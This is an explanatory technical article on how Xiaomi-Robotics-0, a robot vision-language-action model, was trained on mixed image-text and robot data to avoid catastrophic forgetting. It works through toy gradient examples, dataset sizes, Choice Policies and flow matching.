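# How Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was trained on robot actions without losing its image and language abilities

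## What is Xiaomi-Robotics-0, and what was it at risk of forgetting?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an open AI model for controlling robots. It takes camera images and an instruction in everyday language, and produces movements for a pair of robot arms. Xiaomi (2026), the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released it on 12 February 2026. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, announced it that day on the social network Weibo, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. The model has 4.7 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers adjusted during training, and is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the model, reports that each round of computation took 80 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

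"Open" here means that anyone can download the trained weights and the code that runs them. Xiaomi lists six versions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One has had only the broad pre-training, and Xiaomi tuned the other five further for simulated robot benchmarks. Xiaomi released the full code for adapting the model to a new task on 27 April 2026. As of May 2026, it had not released the training data or put any datasets on the site. Outsiders can therefore test which questions the pre-trained version still answers, but they cannot repeat Xiaomi's training exactly or with one part changed.

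In March 2026 Lei said that humanoid robots being tested in Xiaomi's car factory used Xiaomi-Robotics-0 to load self-tapping nuts and move boxes, as TechNode (2026) reported. The paper's experiments used only a pair of arms, not a humanoid, as Stuff (2026) pointed out at the launch. A successor came out in the summer, and TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) dates its open release to 5 August. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes much the same two-part design, and Xiaomi still mixes images and text into the training to protect the underlying model's abilities.

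### What goes in and what comes out

A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it can answer a question about what is on the counter in a photograph of a kitchen. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually make a VLA by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work, and they call the VLM inside it the backbone. Xiaomi started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a VLM made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

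One of Xiaomi's test tasks shows what those recordings contain. The robot has to pick a towel out of a tray, flatten it, fold it in half twice and set it down in a staging area. The instruction might be "Please fold the towel", an example given by Gizmochina. Three cameras record the task, one on each wrist and one with a view of the whole scene. To collect training data, people steered the arms by remote control, and the full recording of one such fold is called a trajectory. Xiaomi aligns the sensor readings to 30 timesteps per second. Each timestep contains three images, the state of the arms and the action at that instant. A fold that takes a minute therefore yields 1,800 timesteps, and Xiaomi's robot data contains about 200 million.

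The model outputs a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. For the towel task, each chunk contains 30 actions, enough for one second of movement. While the arms carry out the end of one chunk, the computer can already be working on the next.

Two networks do this work. The backbone processes the camera images and the instruction, and stores internal features for them, known as the KV cache. A second, smaller network, a diffusion transformer (DiT), then generates the action chunk by flow matching, starting with random numbers and turning them into usable actions in five steps. The DiT doesn't receive the images or the instruction directly, so all its information about the towel and what the user wants comes from the backbone's features.

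The backbone is also much larger than the DiT. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* lists a Qwen3-VL backbone of the same class at 4.4 billion parameters, which would leave only about 0.3 billion of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 for the DiT. Nearly all the weights therefore came from a network that could already answer questions about images. Before training the DiT, Xiaomi trained this backbone to predict actions, which put its existing abilities at risk.

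### How action training damages language

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, and it can be drastic in VLAs. *LangForce* (2026) describes an ordinary VLA on a Qwen3-VL-4B backbone that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even when the input was only text. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a similar collapse in visual question answering after Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct was trained on robot data alone. Xiaomi also saw forgetting in a comparison model pre-trained without image-text data, which scored zero on every question-answering benchmark.

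Training only on robot actions can make a model lose its language ability because the same weights produce both. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. If every example is a robot timestep, the network never has to produce a sentence, and the error measures only its actions. A change that slightly improves the robot's grip on a towel then counts as an improvement even if it ruins the model's ability to form a sentence.

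As a toy example, suppose a network has only two weights, w1 and w2, instead of billions. Language works when w1 = 1, and actions work when w1 + w2 = 3. Training on images and text has left the weights at (1, 0), so language works, but w1 + w2 is 2 too low for actions to work.

Let the action error be ½(w1 + w2 − 3)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight against the slope of the error. Here the slope is w1 + w2 − 3 for both weights, so they change by the same amount at every step. Starting from (1, 0), both rise until they add up to 3, at (2, 1). Actions now work, but language is broken because it depended on w1 staying at 1. The weights (1, 2) would also have brought the action error to zero and left language intact, but nothing in the training favours them over (2, 1).

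If we add the language error, ½(w1 − 1)², and train on both errors together, the first step is the same as before because the language error starts at zero. Once w1 rises above 1, the language term pulls it back, and w2 makes up the difference. Training ends at (1, 2), the only point where both errors are zero.

Xiaomi drew image-text data and robot data at a ratio of 1:6. In the toy example, the ratio affects the course of training more than the final result, so a small share of image-text data may protect against forgetting better than the ratio suggests. The table gives the results for very small training steps. Its last column covers a network without enough capacity, in which w2 is fixed at 0 and w1 has to handle both tasks alone.

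| Language : actions | Highest w1 along the way | Final (w1, w2) | Final w1 if w2 is stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 2.00 | (2, 1) | 3.00 |
| 1 : 6 | 1.84 | (1, 2) | 2.71 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.55 | (1, 2) | 2.00 |

At a ratio of 1:6, the language weight drifts almost as far off as it does with no language data, then comes back. The last part of the error also shrinks nearly three times more slowly than at 1:1. A small share of language data can therefore be enough if training runs long enough for the weight to recover. If w2 is stuck, training longer doesn't help, because no setting works for both tasks and the ratio only determines which one does worse.

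Theorists have studied forgetting in linear models with many weights, where they can prove results, though real networks are not linear. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) links forgetting to alternating projections, a much older mathematical method. In the toy example, action training made one such projection when it moved the weights from (1, 0) to the nearest point on the line w1 + w2 = 3. The paper finds that forgetting after a single pass through the tasks is worst when the tasks meet at intermediate angles. The two lines in the toy example cross at 45 degrees. If the actions had required w2 = 3 instead, the lines would have crossed at a right angle and training would not have changed w1.

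### Is there room for both?

The toy example is encouraging only if the network has room for both tasks. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a VLA does. The researchers started with PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM from Google, and π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had built on it. The two models share an architecture, so they differ only in their weights. The researchers split the weight changes into separate directions and learned how much of each to keep, without training either original model further.

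On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma got 53.8% right and π0.5 got only 8.2%, even though its training had included text tasks. The merged model got 48.7%. On three sets of simulated tasks from the robot benchmark LIBERO, it succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, against 88% to 96% for π0.5. A single set of weights can evidently retain most of the image and language abilities and most of the robot skills. But on questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, the merged model scored 32%, against 44% for PaliGemma.

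Those weights are not halfway between the two models, though. When Aissi and colleagues evenly averaged the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST, another VLA built on it, the resulting model failed every LIBERO task and answered only 22% of the VQAv2 questions. In the toy example, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), which also suits neither language nor actions.

Researchers working on ChatVLA, an earlier VLA, named two causes of the damage, which *LangForce* also discusses. In "spurious forgetting", robot training overwrites the links between images and text. In "task interference", the goals of control and understanding conflict. These correspond roughly to the third and fourth columns of the table. If overwriting is the main problem, adding image-text data to the training mix should repair it, but if the goals compete, some loss will remain at any ratio of image-text data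 to robot data.

### Forgetting words and forgetting chores

A robot can also forget old tasks as it learns new ones. For example, it might learn to open a drawer, then learn to stack bowls and no longer be able to open the drawer. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) reports an encouraging result about this kind of forgetting, though its title could be misread as being about the other kind. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft taught VLAs series of simulated LIBERO tasks one after another, and checked after each new task how well the model still did the old ones.

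They tested Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. These VLAs resisted forgetting only with replay, which means mixing some data from the old tasks into the training on new ones. With 2% of the old data, their success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on average, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks trained from scratch. With 20%, the VLAs lost almost nothing. Without any replay, π0 lost about 70 points on one series of tasks and GR00T lost about 75.

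None of these tests included questions about images, so the result does not contradict the collapse in language. If anything, the two findings are consistent, since both kinds of ability fade when training no longer exercises them. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) describes replay as approximating the original data distribution during later training, and Xiaomi's image-text data does this for the data the VLM was originally trained on.

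The researchers also found that much of the loss was easy to reverse. After π0 had seemingly forgotten a task, it regained its best performance in about 6% to 11% of the training steps it had first needed. They did not test whether lost language abilities would return as quickly. When they swapped parts between earlier and later versions of the model, changes to the backbone harmed old tasks more than changes to the part that generates actions, so the backbone seems to be the more fragile part for chores as well.

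### Why keep these abilities at all?

One reason to preserve the VLM's abilities is that robot data is slow to collect. According to He and Xu's (2026) survey of 232 works, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, it took 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an early Google robot model. Nobody can record a demonstration with every household object and every way of asking for it. Images with text are plentiful, and a VLM has already trained on many of them.

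Developers therefore hope that the robot can use the VLM's knowledge. For example, it might pick up a colander on request even if no demonstration included one, because the backbone has linked the word to pictures of colanders. It might also follow an instruction in unfamiliar wording, or break "clear the table" into steps that it can carry out. In reviewing earlier work, Cai and colleagues call it crucial to preserve the VLM's capabilities if its knowledge is to carry over to actions, and they treat this as a premise of the design.

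The premise is open to some doubt, because a model may lose the ability to compose an answer but still recognise much of what it sees, and recognition may matter more for a robot. The captions that Aissi and colleagues got from π0.5 were broken, but they included words like "Kitchen pan" that suited the scene. π0.5 also did very well on the LIBERO tasks even though it failed at VQAv2.

The March experiments show that starting from a VLM improves a robot model's performance. With replay, π0's architecture averaged 90% success across three series of tasks when it started from PaliGemma's weights, and 66% when it started from scratch. But the researchers never measured whether the model could still answer questions by the end, so the results don't show whether keeping its language abilities contributed to the gain.

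He and Xu point out more generally that a headline success rate does not identify the source of a gain, and they cite cases in which well-tuned models trained only on the target task matched ones with pre-trained vision. A fair test would ask for the colander from two VLAs with the same starting weights and the same robot data, one that kept its image-text abilities and one that lost them.

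## What data did Xiaomi mix, and in what proportions?

Xiaomi trained the backbone on about 200 million timesteps of robot data and more than 80 million image-text samples, drawing six robot timesteps for every image-text sample. Both kinds of data came partly from public collections. Xiaomi recorded the rest of the robot data itself and used other AI models to write or check many of the image-text labels.

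### The robot data

The paper and Xiaomi's project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* give the 200 million figure in timesteps. At 30 timesteps per second, that is about 1,850 hours, or eleven weeks of continuous recording. Some accounts of the launch got the unit wrong. Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi announces its first open source robot model to help robots move* described "about 200 million distinct robot movements", and others referred to 200 million trajectories.

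Two hundred million trajectories would take far longer to record. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the public datasets that Xiaomi used. It has 76,000 trajectories totaling 350 hours, or about 17 seconds each on average. At that length, 200 million trajectories would run for more than a century. Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot recordings from many laboratories, had only 1.4 million trajectories when Khazatsky and colleagues compared it with DROID.

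Xiaomi's own recordings consist of 400 hours of towel folding and 338 hours of Lego disassembly, in which the robot pulls brick structures apart and sorts the bricks by colour. At 30 timesteps per second, these 738 hours give about 80 million timesteps, or 40% of the total.

The remaining 120 million timesteps came from public datasets. Xiaomi gives two examples, of which DROID is much larger. Fifty people at 13 institutions recorded it over a year in 564 scenes. For the other dataset, described in *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) recorded a single arm doing household chores such as closing a laptop or loading a plate. Its 10,689 trajectories average 112 timesteps each, or about 1.2 million timesteps altogether, less than 1% of Xiaomi's total.

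These conversions assume Xiaomi's own rate of 30 timesteps per second. The DROID teams recorded at 15, so their data amounts to about 19 million timesteps, or 38 million if Xiaomi resampled it to 30 per second. The estimate of 1,850 hours is rough because a timestep from a slower recording covers more time. The 40% share is more reliable because it depends only on the rate of Xiaomi's own recordings. With or without resampling, 80 to 100 million timesteps must have come from public datasets other than DROID and MolmoAct.

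The 200 million timesteps are also repetitive. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, and two-fifths of the data shows only bricks or towels. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi's paper on the successor model, describes remote-controlled recordings as highly redundant and limited to a narrow range of tasks and places. For that model, Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers, which need no robot.

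### Where the images and text came from

For general image-text data, the paper cites four public collections: FineVision, Conceptual 12M, Conceptual Captions and Cambrian-1. The largest, *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), merges more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples. Its images range from ordinary photographs to charts, science diagrams and handwriting, and some samples are text only.

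For *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) collected 12 million images paired with text from the web. They relaxed the filters used for the earlier Conceptual Captions, which had 3 million pairs, and tested whether the larger set helped models recognise rarer things.

If Xiaomi used these collections in full, with the seven-million-sample version of Cambrian, they would supply about 46 million samples. The other 34 million or more would have to come from robot footage or from extra questions about the same images.

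Xiaomi turned robot footage into image-text samples because a robot's view differs from an ordinary photograph. In a wrist camera's image, for example, the gripper may hide half of a towel. Training can therefore use a DROID recording in two forms, as timesteps with actions to predict and as images with questions to answer. Xiaomi later reused the whole image-text dataset for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

Some of this material resembles the tests that Xiaomi later used to measure forgetting. FineVision includes AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams that is also one of Xiaomi's benchmarks. Wiedmann and colleagues searched for training images that closely matched images in 66 benchmark test sets. They left the matches in the released dataset because, they argued, a similar image doesn't prove that a test question has leaked. A good score on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect training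 on similar material, not only what the model retained from Qwen3-VL.

### Four kinds of image-text sample

Xiaomi prepared samples for four kinds of task. One is visual grounding, which means locating what a phrase refers to in an image. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the words "blue towel", the answer is the towel's position, usually given as a box around it. One common format, which FineVision also uses, gives the box's centre, width and height as fractions of the image. A towel that fills the middle half of the picture's width and all of its lower half would be (0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5).

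Visual question answering covers almost any question about an image. The examples in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* come from the finished model, but they show what this kind of data looks like. In one, the model has to find the ratio of the largest segment in a diagram to the smallest. It identifies the values as 80 and 16, divides them, and chooses 5:1 from four options.

In captioning, the model describes an image. When asked to describe everything in a photograph of a wooden jetty, it wrote a paragraph about the old planks, the clear water and the white limestone on the shore. Captions in existing datasets often come without a question. Wiedmann and colleagues added requests such as "Describe this image" and varied the wording to teach a model to respond to more than one phrase.

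The fourth kind, embodied reasoning and planning, comes from robot recordings. Some samples are questions about the robot's situation, such as whether the gripper is holding the towel. Others are planning tasks. In the MolmoAct data, "clean up the dishes" breaks down into smaller jobs, such as putting the bowl in the dishwasher and the fork in the sink.

Xiaomi also included point trajectories, which describe a movement as a series of positions in the image. Xiaomi generated them with VLMs but gives few details. Lee and colleagues explain how they made similar data for MolmoAct. They gave each frame of a recording to a VLM called Molmo, with the instruction "point to the robot gripper", and Molmo returned a pair of coordinates. For each frame, they kept the gripper's current position, its final position and up to three positions in between. MolmoAct learned to predict these points from only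 the current image and the task instruction.

A point trajectory is text, but it is also a rough plan of movement, so some of Xiaomi's image-text data may help the backbone learn to act as well as preserve its image and language abilities. Xiaomi trained its robot-only variant without any image-text data, which removed both influences at once.

### Labels written by other models

Labelling tens of millions of images by hand would be slow, so Xiaomi used other models for much of the work. For visual grounding, it combined Grounded SAM, Grounding DINO 1.5 and LLMDet. All three can look for any object a phrase describes, without a fixed list of categories. Grounded SAM can also trace the object's outline pixel by pixel.

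Xiaomi compared the three detectors' results and looked for a consensus. It does not explain how closely they had to agree, but a standard way to compare two boxes is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose two detectors each draw a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a towel, with one box 20 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives a score of 0.67. If the third detector mistakes the tray for the towel, its box may not overlap the others at all, which makes the error detectable.

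The check is weaker when detectors make the same mistakes. Grounded SAM finds objects with the original Grounding DINO, which preceded Grounding DINO 1.5, so the two are not fully independent. Requiring agreement could also remove difficult images. The three detectors are more likely to disagree about a crumpled towel half hidden by a gripper than about one lying flat on a table, but the robot needs to recognise both.

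Xiaomi had VLMs rewrite the existing labels for question answering and captioning. The paper cites Qwen3-VL for this step, which belongs to the same model family as the backbone. Training on these labels may therefore have given the model practice at answering in the base model's own style. This is an inference, since Xiaomi does not report which size of Qwen3-VL it used or how many labels were rewritten.

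If the inference is right, it may help explain why a fairly small share of image-text data could protect the backbone. Answers in a familiar style would act like the language error in the toy example, correcting the weights mainly after robot training had changed them.

Replaying the original training data would be more direct, but developers who build on someone else's model often cannot get it. Lee and colleagues note that the full training details of Qwen2.5, an earlier model in the family, are not public. Rewritten labels could partly substitute for that data, though training would treat any errors Qwen3-VL made in rewriting them as correct.

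### What 1:6 means

Xiaomi sampled image-text data and robot timesteps at a ratio of 1:6, so about one sample in seven was image-text data. It pre-trained the model for 40,000 steps with a batch size of 32,768, the number of samples the model processes before each weight update. On average, about 4,700 samples in each batch would have been image-text data.

The whole run makes 1.31 billion draws (40,000 × 32,768). One-seventh of these, or 187 million, are image-text draws, enough to go through 80 million samples 2.3 times. The other 1.12 billion would cover the 200 million robot timesteps 5.6 times. The table compares this with shuffling all the data together.

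| | Image-text data | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 80 million samples | 200 million timesteps |
| Share of draws at 1:6 | 14% | 86% |
| Passes over the data at 1:6 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Share of draws if shuffled together | 29% | 71% |
| Passes if shuffled together | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Xiaomi's ratio therefore makes image-text data half as common as it would be in a simple shuffle. Training still includes 187 million image-text draws, nearly eight times the number of samples in FineVision.

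The calculation assumes that all 40,000 steps belong to the first stage of pre-training, in which Xiaomi trained the backbone on both kinds of data. A second stage trains only the DiT, using only robot data, and Xiaomi does not specify which stage the figures describe. If the steps were split evenly between the two stages, the backbone would have gone through the image-text data only about 1.2 times. Either way, the calculation slightly overestimates the number of passes, because Xiaomi had more than the 80 million samples it assumes.

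### How often, and how much

How strongly each kind of data changes the model depends on both its sampling ratio and its loss weight, a number that multiplies the error on that data before training updates the model. Halving the loss weight on text makes each text error count half as much, even though the model trains on just as many captions.

For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi sampled image-text data and gripper recordings at 1:9 and also gave the text error a loss weight of 0.1. The combined effect depends on how the software averages the errors. If it averages over the whole batch, text has one-ninth as many draws as the gripper recordings and each draw counts a tenth as much, so text's relative weight is 1:90. If it averages text errors and action errors separately before adding them, the sampling ratio has no effect on the relative weight, which is 1:10. Neither ratio measures how strongly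 text influences the network, because text errors and action errors can differ in size.

Xiaomi gives the sampling ratio for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 but no loss weight. The toy example in the previous section treated 1:6 as the relative strength of the two errors, which is correct only if both have the same loss weight. With a loss weight of 0.1 on language and the errors averaged together, the relative strength would be 1:60. The toy example's language weight, w1, would then climb to 1.97 instead of 1.84 before falling back, and the last part of its recovery would take nearly ten times as long. Copying the 1:6 ratio with a different loss weight could therefore produce quite different results.

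Xiaomi reports no results for any other mixture except the robot-only variant, so its experiments cannot show whether a 1:20 ratio would have protected the backbone just as well, or whether a 1:3 ratio would have protected it better.

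## How does one model learn actions and keep answering questions?

Xiaomi pre-trained the model in two steps. In step one, it trained the VLM on the 1:6 mixture, so the VLM learned to predict actions while it continued to practise answering questions. In step two, it froze the VLM, which means that training no longer changed its weights, and trained the DiT to generate the actions that the robot carries out. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes the steps in this order:

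| | Step one | Step two |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Image-text and robot data | Robot data only |
| Weights that change | The VLM and a few small new layers | The DiT |
| Training method | Next-token prediction for text, Choice Policies for actions | Flow matching |
| Protection for image-text abilities | Practice on image-text data | The VLM's weights stay fixed |

### Practising answers

The VLM learns from image-text samples by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given an image, a question and the beginning of the answer, the VLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct token.

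Suppose an image shows a blue towel and the question asks for its colour. If the VLM gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69. At 0.9, the error is 0.11, so training reduces the error by raising the probability. With a long caption, training makes this kind of correction at every token. Qwen3-VL originally learned to write answers in the same way, so this half of step one continues its earlier training on new material.

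### Predicting a whole chunk at once

A robot timestep comes with a recorded action chunk instead of a written answer. For these samples, Xiaomi gives the VLM a sequence in this order:

images, instruction, robot state, A₁, A₂, …, A_T, S

The robot state describes the current position of the arms, and a small network converts it into a form that the VLM can process. The action tokens, A₁ to A_T, are learned placeholders, and at each one the VLM outputs the action for one timestep of the chunk. The final token, S, is a similar placeholder for scores.

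For the towel task, T is 30. The VLM outputs N versions of the first action at A₁, N versions of the second at A₂, and so on. The first versions from all 30 tokens form one candidate chunk, the second versions form another, and so on, for N candidates in total. At S, the VLM outputs N scores, one for each candidate.

Xiaomi does not give its value of N. The UC Berkeley researchers who introduced Choice Policies used five candidates, which would mean 150 predicted actions for the towel task. The VLM produces them all in a single pass, whereas it writes a sentence one token at a time.

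Xiaomi could instead have turned the actions into text-like tokens and trained the VLM to predict them as it predicts words, as in many earlier VLAs. Xiaomi objects that the conversion rounds the actions off and makes control less precise. Generating the tokens one by one is also slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 to generate one second of movement.

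### Why one prediction can fail

There are several candidates because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a box stands between the gripper and the towel, and the person steered left around it in half of the recordings and right in the other half. If the left route is −1 and the right route is +1, then 0 is the route straight into the box.

If the model may make only one prediction, x, and training uses squared error, the average error is

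½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

This is smallest at x = 0. The model would learn to hit the box, even though nobody who recorded the data ever did.

Xiaomi instead measures error by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded numbers. The average error is then ½|x + 1| + ½|x − 1|, which equals 1 everywhere from −1 to +1, so training would push the prediction neither towards the box nor away from it. If 60% of people went right, L1 error would be lowest for the right-hand route, while squared error would be lowest at 0.2, which still hits the box.

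L1 distance does not solve the problem for longer chunks, because minimizing it chooses the best value for each number separately. If three equally common recordings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the prediction with the smallest average L1 distance is (0, 0, 0), which matches none of them.

### Correcting only the best candidate

Choice Policies avoids this by having the model make several predictions and correcting only the one closest to the recording, a rule known as winner-takes-all. In the box example, a prediction that starts slightly to the left is closest whenever the person went left, and each correction moves it closer to −1. Another prediction can move towards +1 in the same way, so neither has to end up between the two routes.

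Take a chunk of just two numbers, recorded as (0.5, 0.3), and three candidates:

| Candidate | Prediction | L1 distance | Does training correct the prediction? | Predicted score | Score target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.0, −0.1) | 0.9 | No | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second candidate is closest, so training lowers its first number and raises its second. Training does not correct the other two predictions, though they may shift a little because the same network produces all three.

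Each score estimates how far its candidate is from the recording, so a lower score is better. Training corrects all three scores. The first should rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the second should fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the third is already right. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which uses the same method, defines the total error as the winner's L1 distance plus the squared errors of all the scores. Here that is 0.2 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0, or 0.33.

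The robot uses the scores to choose between candidates because it has no recording to compare them with. If 60% of people went right around the box, the right-hand candidate is at distance 0 in 60% of cases and distance 2 in the rest, so its score settles at 0.8, while the left-hand candidate's settles at 1.2. Averaging the distances does no harm because the robot executes one of the two routes, not their average.

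### How well the method works

*Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a humanoid robot that had to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. The team trained on 100 recordings and ran ten trials of each version. For comparison, they trained a model that makes only one prediction.

| How the robot chose its action | Pickup | Handover | Insertion |
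|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate with the best score | 10/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Random candidate | 10/10 | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Average of all five candidates | 9/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Same candidate throughout (best of the five) | 10/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 |
| Separate model with one prediction | 9/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Averaging the candidates ruined the insertion, as the box example suggests. The separate model did much better than averaging, and with ten trials each, the difference between 7 and 5 could easily be chance. Training for a single prediction is evidently not always disastrous, perhaps because many moments in a task allow only one sensible movement.

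The candidates were specialised for different parts of the task, rather than simply being alternative routes. When Qi and colleagues recorded which candidate the robot chose during a full attempt, it mostly chose one for reaching and handover and another for grasping. This helps explain why using the same candidate throughout worked so badly.

Winner-takes-all also has a weakness, because a candidate that never comes closest never gets a direct correction. In the box example, a third candidate stuck at 0 would always lose to one of the other two and could stay there indefinitely. *PlanDiv* (2026), which traces Choice Policies to an older line of work called multiple-choice learning, mentions variants that soften the rule. For Xiaomi, a stuck candidate would waste some training but would not send the robot into the box, because the finished robot does not execute any of these candidates.

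The dishwasher experiments also can't be used to measure forgetting, because the robot's colour-image encoder was frozen throughout and the action errors could not alter it. Xiaomi used the same kind of error to train a whole VLM, and relied on the image-text samples to limit forgetting.

### What the DiT gets from step one

At the end of step one, the VLM can predict actions by itself, but Xiaomi trained a separate network, the DiT, to generate the final actions. Step two drops the action tokens and the score token, so the VLM receives only the images and the instruction. The robot state goes directly to the DiT.

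The VLM still retains what it learned about acting in step one, because that training changed its weights. To predict actions, the action tokens had to draw on the VLM's internal features for the images and the instruction. When a prediction was wrong because those features did not represent the towel's edge precisely enough, training could adjust the weights that produced them. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* likewise says that this kind of training steers the VLM towards features that support action generation and so makes the DiT's training more effective.

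The robot state, action tokens and score token are easy to remove because they come after the images and the instruction in the sequence. In a language model like the one inside Qwen3-VL, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. If Xiaomi kept this restriction, the features stored for the images and the instruction are the same with or without the extra tokens.

For the successor model, Xiaomi tried letting the DiT also use the features of the action tokens, and the results got worse. Xiaomi suspects that the DiT took a shortcut by copying the VLM's predicted actions instead of working out its own from the images and the instruction. That model's two networks were trained together, so the result may not fully apply to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but it is a good reason not to let the DiT use the VLM's predictions.

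### How the DiT uses the VLM's features

The DiT starts step two with random weights and trains on all the robot data. Its own short input consists of a sink token, the robot state, and one noisy action for each timestep of the chunk. The rest of the information it uses comes from the VLM's KV cache.

K stands for keys and V for values. Each layer of the VLM stores one key and one value for every image and text token. At each of its own layers, the DiT computes a query from a noisy action and compares it with the stored keys. The closer the match, the more of the corresponding value the DiT adds to its own features. An action near the start of a towel fold might draw mainly on the image tokens that cover the towel's nearest corner.

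The weights in this comparison have to add up to 1, even when nothing in the cache is useful. Xiaomi added the sink to take weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant entries, which keeps training stable. Xiaomi also made the DiT process actions in order, so that the tenth action can depend on the first nine but not on the eleventh. *π0* (2024), which introduced much of this design, lets every action in a chunk depend on every other.

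The DiT has 16 layers and uses the cache from the last 16 layers of the VLM. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* lists 36 layers for a Qwen3-VL backbone of this class, so the DiT would skip the features of the first 20. The DiT in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has 36 layers and 604 million parameters. Sixteen layers of the same width would have about 270 million, close to the 0.3 billion estimated earlier for the DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

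Xiaomi gave the DiT 16 layers instead of 36 to save time. The DiT runs five times per chunk, so this reduces its work from 180 layer computations to 80. The VLM still has to run all its layers, because each depends on the one before, but it runs only once per chunk.

### Turning noise into movement

The DiT learns by flow matching. Training takes a recorded action, a, and mixes it with a random number, ε, to make a noisy action:

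noisy action = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ (tau) sets the mixture of noise and action, from only noise at τ = 0 to only the action at τ = 1. In training, Xiaomi caps τ at 0.999.

As τ increases, the noisy action moves in a straight line from ε to a. Its velocity, u, is therefore a − ε, and the DiT has to predict this velocity without being given either number separately. The error is the squared difference between its prediction, v, and the correct velocity:

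L = ‖v(images, instruction, robot state, noisy action, τ) − u‖²

Suppose the recorded action is 0.6, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The noisy action is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15, and the velocity to learn is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If the DiT predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04. Following the correct velocity from τ = 0.25 to τ = 1 gives −0.15 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.6, which is the recorded action. A real chunk contains many such numbers, and the DiT predicts a velocity for each.

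(Readers who check this against *π0* will find the velocity printed the other way round, as noise minus action. That paper's rule for generating actions adds the velocity on the way from noise to action, however, so it needs action minus noise.)

Training draws a different τ each time and favours the noisier values. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives the distribution, under which noise outweighs the action in about 65% of draws. This emphasis makes sense because a very noisy action contains little information about the clean action, so the DiT has to rely on the images, the instruction and the robot state.

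### Choosing a route in five steps

To generate a chunk, the model starts with random numbers and follows the predicted velocities from τ = 0 to τ = 1 in five steps of 0.2. With the numbers above and perfect predictions, the value would go from −0.4 to −0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

The path is less direct when there is more than one good action. In the box example, with the left and right routes equally common, the ideal velocity can be worked out exactly. If the random starting value is 0.5, five steps give:

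| τ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The value first moves towards the box because at τ = 0 it is pure noise and carries no information about the route, so the best prediction is the average of the two routes. As τ rises, a positive value becomes better evidence for the right-hand route, and the last two steps move the value there. A start at −0.5 would end at −1 in the same way. Choice Policies handles the two routes with separate candidates, whereas in flow matching the random start determines the route.

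In this example, five steps are occasionally too few to reach either route. If the start is within about 0.05 of zero, the final value is still more than 0.1 away from both. That happens in roughly 4% of cases with five steps and in fewer than one in a thousand with ten. Real scenes rarely divide so evenly, and Xiaomi does not report how the number of steps affected its robots.

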